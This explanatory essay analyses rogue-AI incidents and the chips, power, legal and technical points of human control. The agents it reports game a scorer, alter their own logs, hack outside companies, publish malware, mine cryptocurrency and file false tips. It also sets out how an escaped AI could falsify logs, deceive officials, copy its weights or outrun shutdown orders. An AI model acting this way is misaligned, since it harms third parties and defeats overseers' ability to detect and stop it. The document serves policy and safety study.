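Commentators disagree about whether to call these agents rogue. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* quotes the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward, who thinks the system did what it was asked to do and cheated. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research replies that hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to do the task. Hobbhahn is right under the definition of a rogue AI given earlier.

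### What the agents did not try to do

Ball notes in Hyperdimensional that agents that wanted to survive shutdown would have had reason to copy their weights or seek replacement compute, and these agents did neither. They did take over a program that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running, but they used it to reach other systems rather than to host themselves.

It is unclear whether the agents could have obtained their own weights or found enough chips to run them, so their failure to escape permanently is weak evidence about their abilities. It is better evidence about their motives, because they wrote freely to one another and tried many schemes that didn't work, and a widespread wish to escape would probably have shown up in their messages.

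Some agents volunteered to end their own runs so that the group could learn what the scorer did after an agent submitted its work, and whether a crashed target program would restart in an easier form. Each volunteer had to risk its own task, and sometimes a crash it could not recover from. Coordinators looked for volunteers that had little computing budget left, and pressed reluctant ones to keep their promises. One agent concluded "Sacrifice rational" because it believed its own task was probably lost, although it still had a very large budget.

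An agent that valued its own survival would not reason this way, but Omohundro's chess player might if it had already lost its game and could help another copy win. The sacrifices therefore fit the pattern in the shutdown experiments, where most resistance seemed to come from agents trying to finish the task.

The incident is thus strong evidence that an ordinary goal can lead an agent to use means that nobody authorised, but it doesn't show that such a goal will lead an agent to seek independence. An ExploitGym run ends when the agent submits its answer, so the agent gains nothing from being able to pay for its own computer next year. An agent with a task that never ends would have more reason to copy itself, but the July agents had no such task.

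The agents' cooperation is more worrying, since it weakens the hope that escaped agents with different goals would compete. These agents had different tasks, yet over 90% of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack quickly joined it. One agent that was running low on budget passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and far more budget. A group's project can therefore outlast its members even if none of them tries to survive. However, agents sometimes overwrote one another's work or ignored requests to pause, and not every group would share these agents' interest in fooling the scorer.

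### Anthropic's cases

Soon after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic and Meta announced that their models had hacked real systems during testing. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left Anthropic's evaluation environment connected to the internet, so the models reached real systems without breaking out. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs.

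Anthropic concluded that the models had stuck to their exercises. Each acted alone, none tried to conceal evidence, and in some cases they tried to stop. But the false briefing does not fully explain their behavior. When researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real, Mythos 5 still attacked, though it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm.

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published by Anthropic in October 2026, describes less dramatic behaviour on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Claude usually seems to have been trying to finish a task, and when it met a restriction, it mostly found a way round it instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the effects minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

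In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam and did little harm, but Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it, according to Fortune. That is far longer than the nine days in the Hugging Face case. One false entry in a web form is harder to detect than hundreds of agents attacking servers because it looks much like any other entry.

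Haiku 4.5 was also an old, small model by then. An AI does not need exceptional abilities to act outside its instructions, so the number of such incidents is weak evidence of how close AI systems are to escaping permanently.

### An agent that mined cryptocurrency

Researchers linked to the Chinese company Alibaba trained an agent called ROME to write and run code. *Let It Flow* (2025), their technical report, describes a training system with secure, isolated environments for that code. During training, ROME nevertheless did something closer to acquiring resources for itself, using some of its assigned chips to mine cryptocurrency. It also probed the company's internal network.

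None of the agent's tasks called for mining, and mining would not have helped with them. The developers attributed the behaviour to training by trial and error, in which an agent tries many actions and keeps those that seem to lead to rewards. This explains how an agent might stumble on mining, but not why it would continue. The agent may have been repeating commands from the code it was trained on, which presumably included mining programs.

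When the firewall at Alibaba's cloud business issued alerts, the developers first suspected a configuration error or an outside intruder. After the alerts recurred over several training runs, the developers compared the alert times with the agent's records and found that the agent was responsible. They then added training material on safe behaviour.

An automatic system detected the activity before people understood it, as with OpenAI's alert of 27 June. The mining harmed only the agent's developers, by taking chips away from training and adding to their costs. The mining is closer to what a self-sovereign agent would do than anything OpenAI's agents did, but becoming self-sovereign would take much more planning than running a mining program.

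### Incidents that nobody hears about

Known incidents are a sample biased in both directions. Companies usually have nothing to announce when a test environment contains a model as intended. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* is an exception. The company searched recent evaluations of unreleased models and found no case in which a model had broken through its own test environment to reach outside systems. Models used some configuration errors but did not compromise anything outside. Anthropic has since added a program that blocks apparent escape attempts before they run and alerts a person.

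Failures can also go unrecorded. Anthropic found its July cases only when it went back through old transcripts. Nobody knows what share of incidents companies detect and disclose. Four known cases would imply about eight in total if that share is half, and about eighty if it is one in twenty.

Dividing the four known cases by the 481 million transcripts searched gives a poor estimate of how often AI agents leave their limits. All four cases came from tests built by the same outside partner, and most of the other transcripts may have given the model no opportunity to reach a real system.

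The agents that people catch are also likely to be the noisy or careless ones. OpenAI's agents crashed a service and scanned a network. They often thought about how to get past automatic security checks, but METR found that they rarely and only weakly considered hiding from people. At least 96 of them altered parts of their own activity records, mainly in small tests of ways to fool the scorer. METR's automatic search for these alterations missed some, including those by the agent that started the message board. A model trying to deceive its investigators would presumably be harder to catch.

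In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of METR's investigators calls the attack "a major warning shot" and says it might be the last. A more careful agent might produce no warning, but a long period without reported incidents could also mean that better monitoring and isolation were working. To tell which explanation was right, outsiders would need companies to report how many agents they monitored and how often their monitors caught misbehaviour that staff planted as a test.

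## Chips, electricity and law as points of control

OpenAI's agents ran on the company's own computers throughout the July attack, so OpenAI could stop them once it understood what they were doing. The fourth controllability assumption is that people could find and cut off the hardware of an agent that had moved elsewhere. The fifth is partly legal, because the people who find the hardware may have no right to switch it off.

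### Chips and the buildings that hold them

Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits on chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses them to manufacture most of the leading AI chips, and the American company Nvidia designs more of those chips than anyone else. A few governments acting together could therefore cut almost any buyer off from new AI chips.

The sites that train large models are also hard to hide. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) describes data centres and their power sources as visible physical infrastructure, and suggests that an agreement between states could require known sites to hand over logs of their chip use. Nobody can draw thousands of megawatts unnoticed, either. In July 2026, a fault in northern Virginia made data centres drawing about 3,800 megawatts leave the grid almost at once. According to PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern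 United States, its total load fell by nearly 4%.

But a model needs far less compute to run than to train. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, note that the sites able to run a model are therefore smaller, less visible and more numerous than those able to produce it. A server with eight Nvidia H100 chips draws about 10 kilowatts, so the data centres that left the Virginia grid were drawing enough power for 380,000 such servers. An agent that fitted on one server would have to hide only that server.

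However, a hidden agent would have to stay small. To run thousands of copies of itself, or do the research that might improve it, it would need thousands of servers, and their electricity bills would leave a record. The need for compute therefore weakens the argument's fifth premise, that persistence will grow into supremacy, more than the third, that an agent can obtain the means to persist.

Restricting chip sales gives only limited control, because it doesn't affect chips that are already installed, and some restricted chips reach forbidden buyers anyway. In December 2025, American prosecutors described a smuggling network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. At about $30,000 a chip, that would be more than 5,000 chips, or over 600 eight-chip servers. Owners of smuggled chips would have good reason to hide them from any government searching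 for a rogue AI.

One remedy is to make chips report where they are. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require this of advanced chips sold abroad. A chip can prove its rough position by answering a signal from a computer in a known place. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives *t* milliseconds after the question, the distance *d* to the chip satisfies

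$$d\leq 100\,t\ \text{km}$$

If a chip replies to a server within 5 milliseconds, it is no more than 500 kilometres from that server. A smuggler can delay the reply but cannot make it arrive sooner than physics allows. This method can show that a chip sold to Malaysia has not gone to Beijing, but it cannot determine which building the chip is in or what it is running.

In May 2025, the Trump administration rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era regulation that capped chip exports to particular countries and would have put model weights on the list of controlled goods. Foreign customers can rent American chips without importing any. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to such remote use.

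Control also becomes harder as inference, the running of a trained model, gets cheaper. If the computing power needed for a given ability fell tenfold each year, an agent that needs a hundred servers today would need only one after two years. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies. An agent could also rent servers from many companies at once, and to each it would look like an ordinary small customer.

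International monitoring would help mainly with large sites. Daley imagines a treaty under which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a certain size. The two countries would need help from other states that host chips, and each would worry that inspectors might learn more than they needed to check compliance. A similar worry helped defeat a complete ban on nuclear tests in 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed still allowed underground tests, which would have required intrusive inspection. An AI treaty might exempt small sites for the same reason, and an escaped agent would be most likely to use those.

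### Six ways to stop an AI, ending with the plug

Colgan and colleagues asked what American officials could do if they concluded tomorrow that an AI had escaped its owner's control. They arranged the options as a ladder, with the most precise and least costly first:

1. The developer, or the firm using the AI, detects the problem. The AI might conceal it, or nobody might be watching closely enough.
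2. The developer or cloud company disconnects the AI from the network and cancels its credentials. It may hold others that nobody knows about.
3. The developer shuts down the model. Copies may already be running on other people's machines.
4. The data centre's operator shuts down the facility. The operator may refuse, or may be out of reach or compromised.
5. The authorities compel internet companies to disconnect the facility. They would have to reach every company that provides a connection, using legal powers that are untested, unsuitable or both.
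6. A utility, a grid operator or the government cuts off the electricity. Backup generators may keep the facility running, or the AI may have compute in another country.

Colgan and colleagues point out that a capable AI could cause several safeguards to fail, by deceiving or threatening the people who would order a shutdown, or by breaking into the computers that would carry it out. A long list of safeguards is therefore less safe than it looks. If each of the first five failed one time in ten, independently of the others, all five would fail together only once in 100,000 cases. Failures caused by the same AI would not be independent, so the safeguards would fail together far more often.

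They think cutting the power would be most useful against a moderately dangerous AI on hardware that people can identify. In their example, a medium-sized firm licenses a leading model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it on rented space in a shared data centre. The licence gives the model's developer no control over the adapted agent or its hardware. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals, and collects payments disguised as consulting fees. It creates new credentials through the firm's billing account and sends the firm false logs, so monitoring shows nothing wrong.

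Colgan and colleagues do not base their argument on a threat to civilisation, because officials facing one might quickly disregard the legal obstacles. An AI on the verge of overruling governments would presumably count as such a threat, if officials recognised it. The law therefore matters mostly earlier, when the agent looks like a criminal that costs people money and officials still worry about being sued. Unfortunately, that is also when cutting the power is most likely to work, since an agent strong enough to frighten everyone would probably be able to run elsewhere.

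### The race between an order and a copy

A power cut works only if it takes effect before the agent can move:

$$t_{\text{notice}}+t_{\text{locate}}+t_{\text{order}}+t_{\text{backup}}<t_{\text{move}}$$

The terms on the left are the times people need to notice the problem, find the hardware and obtain an order, plus the time the backup power lasts. OpenAI linked the July intrusion to its own agents nine days after it began. If an order took two more days and the generators ran for one, the power would go out after 12 days. An agent that needed three weeks to find other hardware would be nine days too late. But an agent that already had suitable chips waiting could send them a one-terabyte file of weights in about 13 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. Colgan and colleagues accept that cutting the power is unlikely to work against an agent that can re-establish itself faster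 than people can detect it and issue an order.

The order to disconnect a data centre depends most on law. An operator can switch off its own machines at any time, so the difficulty arises when a private firm will not act. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains that American electricity rules do not provide for urgently disconnecting an industrial site, or for a computer program in one building that harms people thousands of miles away. The Energy Secretary's main emergency power, section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, is meant to supply electricity where it is needed. A 2025 Texas law lets the state's grid operator cut off large new data centres in an emergency, so the equipment for a quick disconnection can exist, but the law was written for electricity shortages.

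Colgan and colleagues consider the courts the realistic route. A federal judge can grant a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing the other side, if waiting would cause immediate and irreparable harm. The government would still need a legal claim against a particular company, and evidence that the agent was on that company's machines. If the agent had falsified the logs, the company might sincerely deny hosting it.

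Courts have helped to shut down hostile software before. In March 2011, Microsoft and US marshals used a court order to seize servers in seven American cities that criminals were using to control Rustock, a network of infected computers that sent spam. The operation worked, but Microsoft had filed its lawsuit under seal the month before and had spent even longer investigating. A highly capable AI might use such a delay to discover the case and hire a lawyer to contest it, which Rustock could not do.

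### What happens when a data centre loses the grid

Colgan and colleagues identify five failure modes, including difficulty physically locating the agent, unresolved legal and institutional uncertainties, and on-site backup power. They cite two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their connection to the grid. Northern Virginia has had at least three such events since 2024.

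The first began on the evening of 10 July 2024, when the lightning protection on a high-voltage line failed. The grid's equipment tried several times to restore the line, which produced six brief faults in 82 seconds. Power Magazine reports that the longest lasted 66 milliseconds and that the voltage nearby fell to between 25% and 40% of normal. Protective systems at dozens of data centres treated the dips as an outage and switched to backup power, according to the National Laboratory of the Rockies. The grid lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand, all of it disconnected by the data centres' own equipment rather than by the utility.

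PJM recorded a second loss of about the same size in February 2025. The third, on 22 July 2026, was the largest in its history. At 7:56 a.m., a mechanical failure took a line out of service, and data centres drawing 2,970 megawatts began moving to backup power. The drop in demand raised the voltage on the grid, which caused another 1,099 megawatts of demand to disconnect. PJM brought supply and demand back within its limits in nine minutes.

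These events suggest that cutting off grid power may not stop an AI. Data centres are designed to keep running when the grid fails, and they can switch to backup power before a person could react. Batteries carry the load while diesel generators start, and many sites store enough fuel for a day or more. Some newer AI data centres generate their own electricity from gas all the time, so cutting the grid connection might not affect them. Police could block fuel deliveries or enter the building, but they would again need legal authority and would have to know which building the AI was running in.

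The same events are evidence against one objection to cutting the power, that it would endanger everyone else's supply. PJM survived losing 3,800 megawatts without warning, and a planned disconnection of a single site would usually be far smaller. Generators do not protect an AI from an operator who wants to stop it, since the operator can turn them off along with the servers. The fourth rung is therefore much more useful than the sixth, as long as someone can persuade or compel the operator to use it.

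Large AI systems also run across many machines, so "there's no single plug to pull," according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Companies are therefore building layers of defence that detect suspicious behaviour, stop the agents involved and cut off the resources they need.

### Eighteen days in June

The best evidence that institutions can control AI is a case in which the US government acted through a company rather than by cutting off electricity. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend access to its two newest and most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone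 within hours.

The dispute had started about a day earlier. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) says that Amazon's security researchers had reportedly found a way round the models' safeguards, and that Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury Secretary. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the government asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the technique the company had reviewed found only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find.

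The government used an "is informed" letter, which notifies a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation requires. The Commerce Department had used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but Rozenshtein believes this was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

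It is doubtful that the law allowed this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the regulation Commerce cited concerns military-intelligence uses in a defined set of countries, including China and Russia, whereas the letter covered all foreign nationals. Inside the United States, the rules apply when a company "releases" technology to a foreigner. People who use Fable 5 see its answers but never its weights or code. The government could reply that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on its answers. But the same rules do not count handing over a finished program as a release of its source code, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from the program.

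Anthropic still obeyed. Eleven days later, one of its customers, the legal-software company Legion LegalTech, filed the first lawsuit. Fortune (2026) reported that by 27 June the government had let Anthropic start restoring Mythos 5 to a group that included infrastructure providers. According to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Commerce ended the licence requirement on 30 June, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day.

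The episode is strong evidence that governments can act quickly on AI. A letter with a shaky legal basis removed two leading models from worldwide use in an evening, although Anthropic, which made them, thought the order was unjustified. Anthropic had employees, bank accounts and offices within reach of American courts and wanted to stay in business. Few firms in that position would defy a national-security order while they argued about its wording.

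But the order worked because the company obeyed it and neither model resisted. An agent running on stolen or rented machines would have no legal department to receive such a letter. The letter also restricted only who could use the models. Anthropic could comply without deleting the weights or turning off any servers, so an agent already running inside the company would have lost only its human users. The worldwide effect was partly an accident, because Americans could have kept using both models if Anthropic had been able to check its users' nationality.

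Export rules would be even harder to enforce on a model whose weights were public. Harvard Law Review points to an exception in the rules for software that has already spread widely, and even without that exception, a letter to the developer could not control copies that other people already have.

### Powers to order a shutdown or demand a report

American states have focused mainly on requiring developers to report safety incidents. Since January 2026, California has required developers of the most advanced models to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Loss of control counts as such an incident only if it causes death or injury, so the July attack probably would not have qualified under that heading. New York has passed a similar law with a 72-hour deadline. In 2024, California's legislature also passed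 a bill requiring developers to retain the ability to shut their models down completely, but the governor vetoed it.

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, have revived the idea in Congress. Under their AI Kill Switch Act, the federal cybersecurity agency CISA could order leading AI companies to install the means to throttle, suspend or shut down their systems. According to DW, this would mean disabling several technical processes rather than throwing a physical switch. An opinion article in CyberScoop argues that the problem will not be that simple to fix.

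The bill would ensure that companies had a way to stop their AI systems, but OpenAI already had one in July and did not realize in time that it needed to use it. A companion proposal, described by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, would give companies seven days to report incidents to a federal department, which would have 48 hours to notify Congress of the most serious. Seven days is reasonable for learning from an incident but far too long for stopping one in progress. More broadly, Colgan and colleagues think current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop an AI and neglect how anyone would carry out the decision.

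The European Union has the clearest written power over models. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine it if it does not comply. A voluntary accompanying code of practice lists loss of control among the risks developers should manage. It gives them two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious security breach, which includes a model copying its own weights elsewhere. But the Act governs the European market, so a company could withdraw a model from Europe and keep running it in the United States.

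Chinese officials have broader powers, acquired largely to deal with forbidden content, cyberattacks and unrest. They can order a company to suspend a generative AI service and, with the central government's approval, restrict network communications in a particular area during a major security incident. Three state-controlled carriers run most of China's internet connections, so the authorities would have far fewer companies to reach than on the fifth rung of the American ladder. Operators of critical infrastructure must report serious cybersecurity incidents within an hour, though this deadline matters only once someone has noticed the incident. These measures would not help with copies of the AI in other countries.

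In *Out of Bounds*, a commentary for the Washington think tank CSIS, Mehta (2026) concludes that the July incident exposed deep flaws in the leading companies' cybersecurity and in the structures that regulate AI. Rasser proposes a permanent agency to review the security risks of advanced models, with emergency legal powers and safeguards against capture by the industry. He would apply the same process to every leading developer. Rozenshtein also wants Congress to set standards and a defined process if the federal government is going to switch models on and off.

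Such an agency could make the next order to a company better justified and less dependent on personal feuds. It would help less against an AI agent that no company controls, unless Congress also gave someone the power to enter a data centre and shut down its servers and generators. Until then, American officials can quickly stop a cooperative company's model but have no comparably fast way to stop one running on a stranger's hardware.

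### Where each control point gives out

The last column of the table uses the four levels of independence that Qu and colleagues described: tool-assisted, self-funding, replicating and adaptive.

| Control point | Who holds it | How quickly it acts | Where it stops working |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent's budget and accounts | The sponsor | Minutes | Level 2, when the agent has its own money |
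| Access to the developer's model | The developer | Minutes to hours after a decision | Level 3, if the agent has copied the weights; at every level if the weights are public |
| A government order to the developer | In the US, the Commerce Department in June 2026 | Hours, with a company that obeys | The same point as the developer's own control |
| The machines it runs on | The cloud company or data centre operator | Minutes, once the operator knows which machines | Level 3, when copies run with other operators |
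| A court order to an unwilling operator | Judges, at the government's or a victim's request | Hours at best, probably days or weeks | Level 3, when copies can start faster than courts can act |
| Network connections | Many private companies in the US; mostly three state-controlled carriers in China | Untested against an AI in the US | Level 3, when copies run at sites nobody has identified |
| Grid electricity | Utilities and grid operators | Seconds to disconnect, then a day or more of backup power | Any level, if the site generates its own power; otherwise level 3 |
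| The supply of new chips | ASML, TSMC, Nvidia and their governments | Months to years | Does not stop an agent on existing chips, but limits its growth even at level 4 |

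## Exercises and studies on stopping an AI that has spread

Most control points stop working once copies of an AI are running on machines that nobody has identified. RAND, an American policy research organisation, has studied what a government could still do at that stage, through a role-playing exercise and an analysis of last-resort measures. Both assume that the AI has already escaped and spread, so they are evidence about the argument's fourth premise, that human control points will fail, but not about how likely an escape is.

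### A crisis meeting about an unknown attacker

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which began in spring 2025. In each two-hour run, 11 to 14 people played members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the US president in a crisis.

In the first turn, participants learned that a massive cyberattack had struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the computers that run water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks were reported worldwide, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, participants learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack, spread through networks around the world and begun taking over factories. The agents did not communicate, and their motives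 were unknown.

Participants' response depended on who had launched the attack. If it was China, they considered it an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted China in an international coalition. If it was a rogue AI, they needed China's help quickly to lock down networks before the agents spread further. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help, so a rogue AI would gain a great deal by making its attack look Chinese.

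Some measures made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and better protecting military communications. Participants in all four runs also wanted to shut down the riskiest machines, but they doubted that the government could do it. They did not know which machines were most vulnerable, and they would have needed help from the companies that make and run the machines, some of which were foreign. Their ideas for attacking the agents directly ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. One group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the communications it would need to coordinate any of this.

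### What the exercise can and cannot show

Many participants thought an effective response to the rogue AI might be nearly impossible. This is weak evidence that a government would fail, because RAND had written the worldwide spread into the scenario. All the participants played American officials, so nobody made moves for the AI or China, and no plan met a real opponent. Participants also had to assume that technology had changed little since 2025, so the exercise left out any better defences people might have by the time such an attack became possible.

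The finding about attribution is more robust. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former officials and the rest were analysts. One run had a single official and another had only officials, yet every group found that its response depended on identifying the attacker. Withholding the attacker's identity made attribution an obvious subject, but the organisers had not told participants that the best responses to different possible attackers would be incompatible.

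OpenAI took nine days to connect the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face to its own agents, which suggests that a week without an answer is realistic. OpenAI could also consult its own records, whereas an agent running on stolen machines might have no owner with records to consult.

RAND plans further runs in which participants may be able to identify the attacker quickly or have better-protected infrastructure. Comparing these with the first four runs could show which preparations change participants' decisions, but not whether those decisions would work.

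### Nuclear explosions at high altitude

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND study, considers three measures that the United States might conceivably take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. It deliberately excludes local measures, above all cutting power to data centres, and attempts to deter or persuade the AI. It also leaves out bombing power stations or computing sites, which would be hard to do worldwide. Vermeer thinks the local and non-technical measures are probably critical to an overall strategy. His pessimism therefore applies only to an AI that has spread around the world and can survive without human maintenance.

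The most drastic of the three measures is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the ground. Each explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse, which induces a voltage in anything that conducts electricity. At its strongest, the pulse reaches about 50,000 volts per metre, which would induce 500 volts in a one-centimetre wire and could destroy small components connected to it. But a windowless building with metal siding reduces the field to a tenth, so the same wire inside would receive only 50 volts. Large data centres may be among the better-shielded buildings.

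Using bigger bombs would not help much, because the strength of the pulse levels off. Detonating them higher up would affect a larger area, but more weakly. Vermeer estimates that one explosion would produce at least 75% of the maximum field over about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Iceland. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so the number of detonations needed to cover a tenth of it is

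$$\frac{0.1\times 150{,}000{,}000}{100{,}000}=150$$

Vermeer offers this as an extreme illustration. Fewer explosions would be needed if weaker pulses did enough damage, but nobody can find out how much damage they would do without setting one off. The explosions would also have to be spaced out, because the atmosphere needs an unknown length of time to recover after each one.

Even if the pulses worked, other nuclear powers might mistake them for a first strike and retaliate. The pulses would also damage the electricity grids people would need to respond, while an AI with shielded robots or backup copies might recover first. If officials knew where the AI was running, cutting the power there would do much less harm.

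### Shutting down the internet

The second measure would stop the AI from spreading further and keep its copies from coordinating. Vermeer describes three ways to attempt it.

| Method | What people would do | Why it might not stop the AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Withdraw routes | Make the largest network providers stop announcing how to reach the addresses they serve | Most of these providers are probably outside the United States, and the AI might find routes through smaller or private networks |
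| Disable the naming system | Shut down the 13 root servers that help computers translate website names into numerical addresses | The AI could use the numerical addresses directly, and stored copies of the records would keep most lookups working for about a day |
| Cut physical connections | Disconnect undersea cables and the exchange points where networks meet | There are more than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of cables, as well as satellites and private links |

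The internet's naming system would be the easiest part for the United States to act against, because nine of the twelve organisations that run the root servers are based there and the other three are in friendly countries. But a capable AI would need this part least, since its main purpose is to let people use names instead of numbers. Physical disconnection would be harder for the AI to get around. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most internet traffic, but slower routes would remain.

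Even a complete shutdown of the internet would leave existing copies of the AI running. People would have to find and remove them offline, while hospitals, banks and emergency services were also struggling without the internet.

### Sending AI after AI

Vermeer's remaining option is to release specialised AI against the rogue one. One kind, which he calls "digital vermin", would copy itself onto computers and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needs. Another, a "hunter/killer", would search for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. In the growth formula given earlier, digital vermin would lower the rate at which new copies of the rogue AI start, and a hunter/killer would raise the rate at which existing copies disappear.

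Both would have to break into computers and spread without waiting for permission, so their makers would be deliberately releasing something similar to the rogue AI they were trying to destroy. Keeping a hunter/killer under human control might make it too slow or too cautious to win. If its makers gave it more independence, they might not be able to switch it off afterwards. But a hunter/killer could use whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to take computing power from machines whose owners were trying to remove it.

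Vermeer considers these tools more likely to work than the other two measures, but highly speculative. He concludes that existing technical tools may not be effective against an AI that has spread worldwide, so governments should focus on prevention and on agreeing plans with one another in advance.

### The case for defending the targets

Vermeer is more optimistic about safeguards put in place beforehand. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater summarise another RAND paper, which proposes that reliable defences against a superintelligence are feasible. They present this as a hypothesis that still needs testing. They argue that even a superintelligence must obey the laws of physics and the mathematical limits on computation and information, so engineers can build defences that rely on those limits.

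In one example, Alice sends Bob a message that an AI called AIvan tries to read. As AIvan becomes more capable, Alice and Bob move their keys offline, shield their equipment and adopt stronger codes. Finally they use a one-time pad, a random key that is as long as the message and is used only once. For any possible message of that length, some key would have produced the same scrambled text, so AIvan cannot work out the real message from the text, however intelligent it is.

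Most codes in daily use offer no such guarantee. They depend on calculations believed to be too hard, and an AI might find a shortcut. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is AI Breaking the Internet?* reported in December 2026 that Anthropic had announced breaking lattice cryptography, which experts had expected to resist even future quantum computers. Anthropic said this had no practical consequences for today's security systems, but the result shows that some limits in RAND's argument are much firmer than others.

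AIvan could also get the message by manipulating Alice or Bob. Vermeer and Heitzenrater propose requiring several people to approve anything important. The AI would have to persuade all of them, and each failed attempt might expose it. But like the steps on the shutdown ladder, these safeguards could fail together, since a forged emergency order that convinced one person would probably convince the others.

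Critics reply that human attackers have already defeated some of these safeguards. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, damaged Iranian nuclear equipment that had no connection to the internet. Critics also doubt that anyone could put layers of guards around every weapon, waterworks and power station in time, and point out that an AI able to invent new weapons might not need to break into anything. They do see one great advantage in the approach, since defending a power station against rogue AI also protects it from criminals and hostile states.

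Alice and Bob's case is also easier than most real ones because they only have to keep a message secret. A power station has to keep accepting its operators' commands, which an AI could try to imitate.

### The security experts' objection

In September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive warned that AI agents might take over the internet, several security experts argued that established defences could largely contain them. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Matt Tait, formerly of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, who saw "zero chance" of Anthropic's most capable models escaping to run in the wild, because they need specialised machines that essentially exist only in data centres. Matt Hartman, a former official at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, thought that companies could manage the risk by monitoring agents and restricting their permissions,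 though this would sacrifice some speed and capability.

Aguirre told the Associated Press that an escaped AI could rent machines from a cloud company or use them without the owner's knowledge. *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026) also reports the opposing view of the computer scientist John Thickstun, who considers such an escape completely unrealistic because so few sites can run the best models. The small number of sites limits where an AI could hide, but it does not rule out an AI running unnoticed at one of them.

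A smaller model could hide in many more places. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that a model with 9 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, could run on eight of the nine kinds of cheap connected device tested. At one byte per parameter, its weights would take up about 9 gigabytes, while those of the largest models take up hundreds. Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* expect that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored network would look suspicious.

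Small models could not yet reliably complete the whole process of replication, and Zhou and Freeman expect the number of copies to take days to double. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said that running a small model on cheap televisions did not amount to a security crisis, according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). A model that fits on a television is also much less capable than the best models defenders can use against it.

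Ordinary malware has spread far faster than that. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), by the researcher who stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017, notes that the SQL Slammer worm of 2003 doubled every 8.5 seconds and reached almost every vulnerable computer within ten minutes, too fast for any human response. Defences that depend on reacting quickly are already failing against human attackers too. In 2025, criminals who had broken into one computer took an average of 29 minutes to reach another or gain greater access, while organisations could take days to respond. MalwareTech recommends removing the weaknesses beforehand, for example by not leaving administrators' passwords where an intruder can find them.

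### How far ahead the attacker is

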